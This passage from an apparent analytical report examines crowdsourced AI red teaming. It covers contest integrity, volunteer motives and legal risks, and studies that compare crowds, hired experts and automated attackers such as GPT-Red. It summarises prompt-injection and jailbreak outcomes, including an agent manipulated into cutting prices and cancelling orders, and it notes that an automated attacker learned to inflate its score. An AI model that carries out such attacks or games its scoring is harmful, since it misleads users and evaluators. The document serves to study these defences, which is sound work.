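Contests train new testers, which eases the shortage, but that training is also open to people with bad intentions. Some may enter to learn how to attack models or to leave with methods that work. They are hard to count because they behave just like people who want to win. The pool of possible learners is fairly large. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members, and its chief executive told Kahn that a student without a technical background could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

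How much a contest helps bad-faith contributors depends on the model. Anyone can already practise on a released chatbot at home, although a contest adds clear goals and quick feedback. An unreleased model, or one without safeguards, offers much more to someone collecting attacks, so it makes sense to vet people for those tests and leave the other tests open to anyone.

### What the defences cost

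| Defence | Whom it hinders most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous models | People pushing a ranking | Low, but skilled users may still recognise a model |
| Removing duplicates | People who flood a test with copies | Loses evidence of how often different people find the same flaw |
| Hidden control questions | Careless or joking raters | Excludes some honest raters |
| Reputation | Repeat offenders | Requires lasting accounts and disadvantages newcomers |
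| Vetting | People collecting attacks | Fewer and less varied testers |
| Secrecy agreements | Vetted testers tempted to publish or sell | Outsiders can't check the results |
| Withholding attacks | Outsiders collecting attacks | Researchers can't study or verify them |

Removing duplicates can make vote manipulation much more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that if a site ignored repeated prompts, a manipulator would spend about $2.20 preparing each new one, or about $453,000 for the 206,000 prompts in their example. But if a prompt counted as used only after someone voted on it, the manipulator could reuse it until the favoured model appeared, cutting the cost to about $6,900. Ignoring repeated prompts would also take some influence away from honest visitors, because many of them ask the same common questions.

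Ju and colleagues included a hidden control question, whose answer they already knew, in each crowdworker's task and discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong. If honest raters answer yes-or-no control questions correctly 95 percent of the time, requiring three correct answers would exclude about 88 percent of people who answer at random, but also 14 percent of honest raters. A malicious rater can answer the obvious questions correctly and lie on the rest. Organisers also can't use disputed cases as control questions, although a false label often does the most harm in those cases.

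Logins let a site keep a record of each voter, but people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. Huang and colleagues also tested publishing slightly altered scores, which helps catch manipulators who copy the public ranking to look normal. Larger alterations catch more manipulators but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

Openness about the votes can also help manipulators. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, published its method for identifying unusual voters. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site was to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. By April 2026, Arena was committing only to publish "a fraction of the data", without giving a reason in the policy. In the most realistic simulation by Min and colleagues, manipulators with the full voting history raised a model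 by about five places, and those with only the published scores raised it by about three. Keeping votes private may therefore reduce manipulation, but it also makes any manipulation harder for outsiders to discover. Arena still invites visitors, in its *FAQ*, to vote as often as they like.

Withholding attacks from publication does not stop the entrants who wrote them from misusing them. Dziemian and colleagues kept nearly all of their benchmark's attacks private, but each entrant still knew the attacks they had written.

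### The entrant who keeps the best attack back

An entrant can finish near the top of a contest and follow every rule without ever submitting their best attack. They may be saving it for a bigger prize, planning to use it, or worried about what the company would do with it. Not all of these reasons involve bad faith, but in each case the model looks safer than it is.

Some scoring rules let entrants withhold their best attacks without losing points. The main leaderboard of the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge counted only one success per entrant, model and scenario, so someone who had already succeeded with a clumsy attack gained no further points by submitting a better one. A separate prize for the attack that works on the most models and scenarios would give entrants a reason to submit their best work.

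Organisers may still have a record of a withheld attack if the entrant tried it on the contest platform. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, entrants never submitted about 204,000 of their 271,588 attempts, and the organisers could run their automatic judges on those as well. If the judges wrongly accepted 1 percent, someone would have to sort through about 2,000 false successes. Many of the real successes would not have been withheld on purpose, because entrants don't always notice that an attack has worked. An entrant who knew about the check could also develop the attack off the platform, on a publicly available model.

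The other defences are little help. This entrant has an excellent reputation, and a respected professional can pass vetting and still withhold an attack. A secrecy agreement stops people from telling others what they know, but it doesn't make them report it to the organisers. An agreement to hand over every attack would be almost impossible to enforce, because the organisers can't know what an entrant has left out.

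Organisers of a large contest should assume that at least one entrant has withheld a successful attack. If each of the 50 most active entrants independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 92 percent. So even if nobody submits a successful attack, the model's developer can't conclude that nobody found one.

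## Volunteer communities: motives, strain, legal risk and retention

Many people who attack AI models never enter a contest. They choose their own targets and decide whether to report what they find, publish it or do nothing with it. How much companies learn from them depends on their motives, the strain and legal risk they face, and how long they keep going.

### What volunteers do outside contests

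After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, hobbyists posted screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, and found failures in later models within hours of each release. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports that a few prolific users collected the results in public repositories, which developers also used to find gaps in their own models. In May 2023, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator started BASI PROMPT1NG, a Discord group where members share their methods, according to VentureBeat.

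Other people organise what the attackers find. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance keeps a database of AI flaws and incidents. The security community OWASP debated what should count as a vulnerability in a language model, then chose ten to warn developers about. Tools such as garak let people run a set of attacks on a model in a structured way.

Most of the people that Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for keeping track of their prompts or the models' answers, though many thought they should have one. One interviewee had instead gathered other people's jailbreaks in a blog post and credited each author. Without such collections, a discovery may survive only as a screenshot that nobody can search for.

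The size of these communities depends on who counts as a member. One interviewee guessed that at most a dozen people were actively experimenting and inventing methods on Twitter around the start of 2023. Gray Swan's Discord community has about 15,000 members, including people who joined to watch or learn.

### Why people do it

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve people they approached who were not men agreed to take part.

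Most of the interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or for enjoyment. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described a kind of trance of trial and error that could last an hour or two without any plan. Some saw the models as a new medium for art.

Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Others were more concerned about misinformation, automated hacking or products that anyone could hijack with a sentence of text. Several doubted that the rude or offensive answers that got the most press were the most harmful.

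Outside rewards played a smaller part. Some interviewees attacked models for a living, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned the credit they got for a good post. One had reached about 100,000 people by getting ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer.

The study is good evidence of what attracted early enthusiasts, but the novelty of ChatGPT probably made curiosity and fun unusually strong motives at the time. The researchers also recruited people who published their attacks openly and were unlikely to admit to malicious aims. Because the researchers spoke only to people who were still active, they could not learn why others had stopped.

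Professionals give somewhat different reasons. In 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reported that its interviewees wanted to fill technical gaps, respond to their organisations' priorities or help put legal requirements into practice. Many became interested after seeing ordinary users post jailbreaks online, so hobbyists influenced the research field even without working in it.

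### When a hobby becomes a service

Some of these motives last better than others once a company organises the work. A contest can still be fun, because hobbyists were already setting each other similar challenges. But it fixes the target and the forbidden action, which leaves less room for someone who likes to follow a stray question.

Secrecy is a bigger threat. A hobbyist who wants recognition gets little from a private bounty whose rules forbid any mention of the work. Someone who wants to warn the public has even less reason to accept those rules. People worried about the models might still accept secrecy if they saw their reports lead to fixes, but Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teaming finds are ever fixed. Secrecy probably matters least to people who want a job, because the company can hire them itself.

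Critics object that wealthy companies are getting valuable work for free. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with the early moderation of social media, and Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, trace moderation back to unpaid members who enforced the rules of their online communities. As the platforms grew, moderation became an industry with a large contract workforce. The critics worry that AI companies will repeat the pattern, relying first on goodwill and then on cheap labour.

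Gillespie and colleagues object more strongly to asking people from marginalised groups to test models for prejudice. Such testers often have to draw on painful experiences to do it well, and the paper warns that the relationship can become "transactional, extractive, and exploitative". A black tester who gets a chatbot to produce a racist joke may also feel insulted by it in a way that a white tester would not.

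The usual reply is that volunteers choose the work and benefit from it. This seems right for most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, who picked their own targets, stopped when they got bored and kept the credit. They would probably have done the same even if no company had read their posts, so it is hard to say that the companies took anything from them.

The reply is weaker when an organiser sets the task, keeps the results and sells a service based on them. In the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, about 92 percent of entrants won nothing. They may have gained skill or reputation, but these help a student looking for work more than someone with a settled career in another field. A certificate has little value unless employers recognise it.

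Paying every volunteer would not solve all of these problems, and it would turn some hobbies into badly paid jobs. Organisers could more easily say in advance who will own the attacks, credit people who want credit, and tell volunteers what happened to their findings. They should pay volunteers recruited for their experience of discrimination, because these people draw on that experience as well as giving their time.

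### Distress, moral strain and fatigue

Attacking models can wear testers down in at least three ways. Disturbing text or images can upset them, whoever produced the material. They can also feel guilty about having tried to produce it. And long hours are tiring even when the material is harmless.

There is very little direct evidence on volunteers' motives, strain, legal risk or retention. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming, and all of them had paid jobs.

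Eight of the nine red teamers in the survey had dealt with hate speech, and the same number had dealt with self-harm. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, in stretches of about an hour and a half. In the full sample, most people spent 30 to 40 hours a week on it, and the median stretch was three and a half hours.

People who spent more hours a week with the material slept worse (r = 0.36), as did those who worked for longer without a break (r = 0.43). Even if the material caused the poor sleep, these two factors would explain only about 13 and 18 percent of the variation in sleep quality. Both correlations come from the full sample of 67 people, 58 of whom did no red teaming. On average, people rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

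The evidence of moral strain comes mostly from interviews. One red teamer had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language, then bring this back to the team to process together. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at this work, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another tester preferred prompts from a prepared list because it was reassuring not to have invented them.

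In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that playing the attacker is a separate hazard from seeing what the attack produces. They base this on other occupations and past experiments, not new data. Their most relevant example is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text.

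The experiment makes it plausible that abusing a chatbot can be stressful. But stress during a session is not the same as lasting harm, and most red teaming is done in text. Pendse and colleagues also cite slaughterhouse workers and soldiers who killed in war, but these are weaker comparisons because those people did real harm.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from content moderators. In a survey of 188 moderators, those who saw distressing content more often were more distressed. But some moderators screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, while a hobbyist typically spends between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. A volunteer who tests whether a model will help with tax evasion may see nothing upsetting.

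There is also some evidence that the work can be pleasant. Anthropic measured the wellbeing of its crowdworkers in 2022, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the workers felt positive about the task. Workers who hated it could stop, so those who stayed may have been the least affected. The same may be true of hobbyists who say jailbreaking is fun.

Fatigue is easier to estimate from contest records. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025, the 50 most active entrants averaged about 4,800 attempts each in three weeks, or nearly 230 a day. At two minutes an attempt, that would be more than seven and a half hours a day, five times the typical unbroken stretch among the employed red teamers. Tasks such as hiding instructions in a fake marketing email are unlikely to cause nightmares, but three weeks at this pace would exhaust most people.

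Volunteers who check other people's submissions may be at greater risk than the attackers. They can't choose what they review, they miss the fun of finding a new trick, and they may see the worst results from hundreds of people. Their work is much closer to content moderation, so findings about moderators probably apply better to them. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content can cloud a person's judgment, so the strain may reduce reviewers' accuracy as well as their wellbeing. Overload alone can drive reviewers away, as when curl's maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month.

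### Protections, and who gets them

Zhang et al., Pendse et al. and Gillespie et al. suggest or describe many protections. Some are free, but others require an employer or at least a colleague.

| Protection | Main purpose | For an unpaid person working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and the right to refuse a topic | Less distress | Free to avoid any topic, but gets no warning |
| Blurred, grey or silent media | Less distress | Available if the person has the right software |
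| Prompts written by someone else | Less guilt | Available only if others share theirs |
| A separate account or user profile for attacks | Separation of the role from the self | Easy to set up |
| Discussion with other testers afterwards | Less guilt and isolation | Depends on finding a community |
| Varied tasks and limits on hours | Less fatigue | Nobody else sets the limits |
| Counselling paid for by an employer | Help with all three | Missing |
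| News of what the company fixed | A sense of purpose | Depends on the company |

Pendse and colleagues take the idea of the separate profile from actors, who use rituals to leave a character behind after a performance. They also suggest that red teamers form a professional body like an actors' union, which could bargain for time to recover and help contract workers get health insurance. Such a body would help people who move between paid contracts, but hobbyists have no employer to bargain with.

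The evidence for these measures is thin. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which those who talked to coworkers were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly better off. The services may still have helped, since people in the worst condition are the most likely to seek treatment.

All 67 people surveyed by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support. Five of the nine red teamers used it, compared with 43 of the other 58. The researchers conclude that red teamers underuse the support, partly because the role is so new. But if red teamers were as likely as everyone else to use it, a sample of nine would still include five or fewer users nearly one time in five.

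Low use of mental health support doesn't show that volunteers are fine. Nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON event, and the organisers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it, because of stigma or because they don't recognise the problem. A one-day volunteer may also feel worse only after going home, when the therapists are no longer on call.

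Hobbyists' most realistic protection is probably support from other hobbyists. Gillespie and colleagues think informal online groups can give testers a place to talk about experiences they would rather not describe to their families. When a platform closes such a group, it removes the jailbreaks shared there, but testers also lose that support.

### Bans, lawsuits and the case for a safe harbour

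Volunteers who test a company's model without permission usually break its terms of service, whatever their motives. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing works. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and a company may also block their credit card and email address.

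Researchers who are banned can lose more than the project that led to the ban, because they may need the same account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond to this risk by studying milder problems, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing their findings only with friends. Many test models such as Meta's Llama, which they can run on their own computers without an account. These observations come from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is. They could understate it, since people too worried to start were not part of the conversations.

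Lawsuits seem to be a more distant threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who get around technical locks. Longpre and colleagues mention researchers who were targeted under these laws, but those researchers worked in conventional computer security. The paper's nearest AI example is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. A hobbyist without a newspaper's legal budget might give up after one letter from a lawyer.

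Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for people who test in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping the details private for 90 days. Companies would promise not to sue these testers. They would also promise not to suspend the testers' accounts, or at least to offer a fair way to appeal a suspension. Someone other than the company would have the final say on what counts as good faith.

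Longpre and colleagues propose that protection depend on conduct, which an investigator could check afterwards, so criminals could not gain it just by claiming to be researchers. A person who sold a jailbreak or used it to steal data would break the rules and lose protection. This works for lawsuits, where there is time to investigate, but less well for suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking for help with a weapon has to decide at once whether to block them.

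To deal with this, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, non-profits or a government research programme approve testers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would suit academics but do little for the worker at the cannabis farm, whom no university has a reason to vouch for. Hobbyists would benefit more from an independent appeal after a suspension.

Companies also can't promise protection from criminal law. In some places, generating certain images is illegal even as a test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the broader case for protecting researchers to US lawmakers, noting that Congress encourages protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

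### What companies and platforms have granted

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing promise on security research to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal in 2024. The scope remained somewhat unclear, since a hobbyist could reasonably wonder whether "academic" excluded them. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security work and kept the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

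In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would not charge people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne asked the department to clarify this, then in January 2026 published its own standard for companies to adopt instead.

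HackerOne (2026) says companies that adopt the standard agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some of their terms of service and support the researcher if someone else sues. These commitments cover only systems that the company owns or controls. If a shop adopts the standard but builds its chatbot on another company's model, a tester may be protected from action by the shop but still lose their account with the model's developer. The announcement also includes no specific promise that companies will leave testers' accounts open.

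The largest AI developers have preferred to choose their testers. OpenAI commissions work from a network of vetted outsiders, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, asks researchers to do no more than is needed to prove a flaw and to coordinate with the company before publishing it.

Some platforms have meanwhile become stricter. In December 2025, Reddit closed a popular forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks, without warning according to one user, and cited its rule against interfering with the site's normal use. PiunikaWeb (2025) also reported that, from 15 January 2026, the terms of X (formerly Twitter) would explicitly forbid jailbreaking. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models. Its *Red Teaming* policy forbids customers from attacking any of these models without approval, and those who do risk a ban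 from the whole platform.

These changes make official contests and bounties the safest places to attack a model, because entrants have permission. This suits companies and keeps some dangerous methods off public forums, but it lets the organisers and their sponsors choose which models and harms people test. Volunteers worried about something else, as the artist was about Midjourney, have to take the risk themselves.

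### Keeping people involved

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models. He said the company's Discord community has not shrunk, but that keeping it engaged had taken a lot of work, without which "it definitely would be shrinking". Gray Swan sells the services of skilled testers, so it has some interest in describing them as scarce, but the claim is still believable given how much more technical the work has become.

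Many hobbyists took up jailbreaking partly because it required so little knowledge. Inie and colleagues describe it as the first kind of computer hacking that people could do in ordinary language. Gray Swan's beginner challenges and certificates may restore some of that easy access, but people also have to want to do the work.

Better-protected models may also reduce the enjoyment. Outside the 50 most active entrants, people in the late 2025 Arena made about 80 attempts each. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, so someone who made all 80 against that model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Against Claude Opus 4.5, where the success rate was 0.5 percent, the chance would have been only about one in three. It would probably have been even lower for a beginner with only one or two ideas, so a newcomer who starts with the strongest model is likely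 to leave without ever having won.

A stable Discord membership count is weak evidence of low turnover. The number can stay at 15,000 while beginners replace experienced people who leave, and people who lose interest often remain listed as members. Only 464 people entered the late 2025 Arena, about 3 percent of the community's size. Almost 2,000 had entered the larger challenge that spring, but that challenge offered more than four times as much prize money, so the difference doesn't prove that people had lost interest.

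It would be more useful to know how many of the most active people return. The Arena would have had roughly 18 percent fewer attempts without ten of its top 50 entrants, and about 3 percent fewer without a hundred of the others.

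## How crowds compare with hired experts and automated testers

If a few dozen people do most of the attacking in a contest, a company might do better to hire them or train a model to do the same work. It is hard to tell, because a crowd, a hired team and a model differ in almost everything that affects the result.

A crowd contains hundreds of people of very unequal skill, so a claim that people beat a machine could mean that somebody in the crowd did, that the best individual did, or that the average person did. If each of 300 entrants independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking an agent, the average entrant almost always fails, but there is a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

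These comparisons also rarely involve equal effort. An automated attacker can make 800 attempts on an agent unattended, while a person who spent two minutes on each would need nearly 27 hours. Equal numbers of attempts favour people, who can think for longer about each one, while equal time favours automated attackers. A buyer would probably prefer to compare them at equal cost, but prize money doesn't reflect most of the crowd's labour, and an automated attacker may cost far more to train than to run.

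### The crowd, its best member and a machine

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues made one of the more careful comparisons. Entrants in their contest and an automated search attacked the same agents in 29 scenarios, and most of the agents were protected by a published defence. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and revise them based on the results.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
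|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| Two other individuals who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The crowd clearly did best, but it also had far more chances. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once on each. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped the search a lot, because its results varied widely from run to run. If the search had a 69 percent chance of breaking each scenario, three independent runs would have broken about 97 percent of them. The gain would be smaller if some scenarios were too hard for it.

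The gap is smaller when the search is compared with a single person. The best person beat it by about two scenarios, but only three people tried all 29, so this was the best of three rather than of the whole contest. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts on each.

They also describe people as more efficient, with the best participant needing as few as 50 queries. That figure appears to count only the successful participant's queries. If 400 people each made 50 queries and one of them broke the agent, the crowd would have used 20,000 queries.

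Other conditions favoured the automated search. Entrants did not know which defences were in place, or whether there were any. Against defences that filter suspicious text, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which indicated whether its attempts were getting closer to success.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that companies could not rely entirely on automated attacks, "at least for now". Their evidence supports this for the tools of 2025, but it does not show that a typical person was better than the automated search, since two of the three people who can be compared with it did worse.

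### Did better players choose automation?

Automation seems to do better in a much larger dataset. The data come from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Dreadnode, which makes automated red-teaming tools, runs the site. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, most of which involved extracting a secret from a language model. It counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5 percent of cases where they automated at least some attempts, compared with 47.6 percent of cases where they worked only by hand.

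The automated group had 347 cases, about 5 percent of the total, and all of them used programs that users had written or adapted. In 187 of these cases, the user had also worked by hand on the same challenge. The success rate was 63.1 percent in these mixed cases and 76.9 percent in the purely automated ones.

The published figures suggest that the higher success rate of automated attacks does not come from people using them on easier challenges. If the manual success rate for each challenge is weighted by how many people used automation on it, so that the mix of challenges is the same, the average is still about 48 percent, which leaves a gap of about 22 percentage points.

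Skill and persistence are harder to rule out. People who write programs to attack a model probably know more about computers and are more determined than the average visitor, and Mulla and colleagues did not adjust for either difference. The way they sorted sessions also partly builds persistence into the result. They initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so visitors who gave up after a few tries counted against the manual group. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged eight.

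So better or more committed players quite likely chose automation, and the data cannot show how much of the gap this explains. Automation probably did help with some tasks. On one challenge that 33 people tried, about half used automation and nine of them succeeded, while nobody succeeded by hand. A fairer test would assign people at random to work with or without automation, or compare the same person's results both ways on similar challenges.

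Successful manual solutions were usually quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. This is also partly a selection effect, because people who quickly solve a puzzle by hand have no reason to write a program for it. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should come up with promising ideas and use programs to try variations. That advice is sensible, although the lower success rate when users mixed the two methods doesn't support it. Users may have mixed them mainly when they were struggling with a challenge.

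### What seven hired experts found

For *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) hired seven experienced red teamers through a specialist company to test a defence against prompt injection. The defence turns text from strangers into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. The experts worked a total of 144 hours, which cost about $20,000. They attacked four models acting as banking assistants and could see each model's replies and actions.

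They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. The cost came to about $139 an hour and $52 per successful strategy. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025 offered $4.63 in prizes per successful attack, but that figure leaves out unpaid work, and the tasks were different.

The researchers also ran two automated attackers. One learned by trial and error to write short additions to existing attacks, and the other was an AI agent that wrote and revised whole attacks. The table shows how many of the 42 banking tasks had at least one successful attack. "All attackers" means the experts and both automated attackers.

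| Model | No defence: experts | No defence: all attackers | With defence: experts | With defence: all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

These counts come from the published percentages. Zhang and colleagues say the pooled results cover 45 tasks, but the percentages for these four models convert to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 42, the number the experts attempted.

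The automated testers broke 15 tasks that the experts had not when GPT-5.4 mini ran without the defence, so a company that relied on the experts alone would have considerably overestimated the model's safety. With Claude Haiku 4.5, also without the defence, the experts had already broken almost every task, which left the automated testers little to add.

The automated testers added nothing on the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they had not attacked those models directly. The researchers only replayed attacks that the testers had developed against weaker models, and such attacks often fail on stronger ones. The experts had worked directly on both models. The result is therefore good evidence that skilled people can find weaknesses in strong models, but it doesn't show that an automated tester aimed at the same models would have failed.

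It is also unclear how much the experts added to the machines, because Zhang and colleagues give no matching count for the machines alone. They report separate results for each machine, but for a different mix of tasks. No public crowd attacked the same tasks, so the study can't show whether a crowd competing for $20,000 in prizes would have achieved more than the seven experts did.

### GPT-Red

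OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated attackers as good at producing many attacks but prone either to repeat known strategies or to come up with new ones that did not work. In July 2026, the company presented a model that it had trained specifically to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and rewarded it for successful attacks, while training a varied group of defending models to resist them. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind.

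OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

The conditions were very unequal. Arena entrants divided their effort among 13 models whose names they did not know. GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main round and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red had one target at a time and could test and revise its attack on that target before submitting it. During training, it often also had access to the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, which contest entrants do not see.

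The human figure of 13 percent is also hard to interpret. OpenAI calls it a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate. It is very unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which the whole crowd broke GPT-5.1 in the original contest, because that share must have been at least 35 percent. Dziemian and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of any model, at 35 percent.

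The 13 percent more likely describes a typical human attack. Wallace and colleagues started with scenarios that each included a human-written attack, and replaced that attack with a new one. If they scored the original attacks on GPT-5.1, many of these were probably aimed at other models. Their finding that the ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack and could not test it also fits this reading.

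GPT-Red's attacks were therefore much better than the average human attack in this setting. It is unknown whether GPT-Red beat the crowd as a whole, or would beat the best entrant given the same access and a single target. Wallace and colleagues note that the result does not show GPT-Red is better than people in every setting, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it does not try.

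Other tests suggest that GPT-Red's skill is not limited to the Arena. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easier tasks and better on the harder ones.

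OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the copy of the Arena, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model fell below 4 percent of attempts. The old human attacks from the contest all failed too, though the automatic judge wrongly counted one as a success. This is a real improvement, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks and the human attacks were months old, so neither result shows how well the model would resist new attacks that people developed for it. Entrants in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest still occasionally succeeded against a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

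Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that build up over several exchanges, and on getting models to produce forbidden content. People are probably most useful in these areas for now, but OpenAI plans to extend the training to all of them, so that advantage may not last.

### What is left for people

Even if machines can write most attacks, people might still choose the goals, notice harms that nobody had listed, judge which failures matter, and check the developers. The evidence for these roles varies.

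The view that people should choose the goals rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) proposes that a person describe what to test in ordinary language and that an AI agent select the attacks, run them and report the results. The agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout this way, with no human-written code, and about 85 percent of its attacks succeeded. This shows that people can hand over the execution, but not that they choose better goals than a model would, because the researchers supplied the goals and did not test any chosen by a model. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which has an interest in selling the arrangement. People also set the objectives for GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine, so that test doesn't show who chooses better either. OpenAI had found that more capable models could help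 think up goals for attackers.

In at least one clear case, people noticed something new. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker rewarded only for extracting forbidden text would not have been rewarded for reporting this, but one told to look for anything strange might have found it. These testers were also not an open crowd, since OpenAI had brought them in before release. A larger and more varied group would plausibly notice more, but nobody seems to have tested this against a modern automated tester.

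Judging what matters involves two jobs. The first is checking whether an attack really worked, and the need for people there is fairly well established. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers had learned to raise its score without achieving anything meaningful. They checked all their automated attacks by hand and used human judges for contest entries when the entrants appealed. Wallace and colleagues needed a person to discover that the only recorded success against GPT-5.6 was an error. The second job is deciding which real failures are serious enough to fix first. That depends partly on values, and even experts disagree about harm, so the case for leaving it to people rests more on who should decide than on who is more accurate.

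Checking a developer becomes more important when the developer owns the strongest tester. OpenAI has a good reason to keep GPT-Red inside the company, which is to stop criminals from using it. But outsiders then can't run GPT-Red on OpenAI's models to confirm the published success rates, or on a competitor's models for comparison. They have to trust OpenAI's results or find failures in some other way.

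According to OpenAI, outside experts at CAISI found conventional security flaws in one of its agent products. The experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

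CAISI's testers were government specialists working with the company's cooperation, so their success is weak evidence that volunteers could have done the same. Public contests show that crowds can break released models, so they have some value as a check, but the claim that they would catch failures a developer's best automated tester had missed is based on argument rather than evidence. The most direct test would be to hold a contest on a model that such a tester had already examined, give entrants their own automated tools, and count how many of the failures they found were new to the developer.

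## Whether volunteers can replace professional assurance

A crowd can find failures that a developer missed, but a hospital, a bank or a regulator usually wants assurance. Contests are cheap and professional evaluators are scarce, so it would be convenient if enough testing by outsiders provided that assurance.

### What assurance requires

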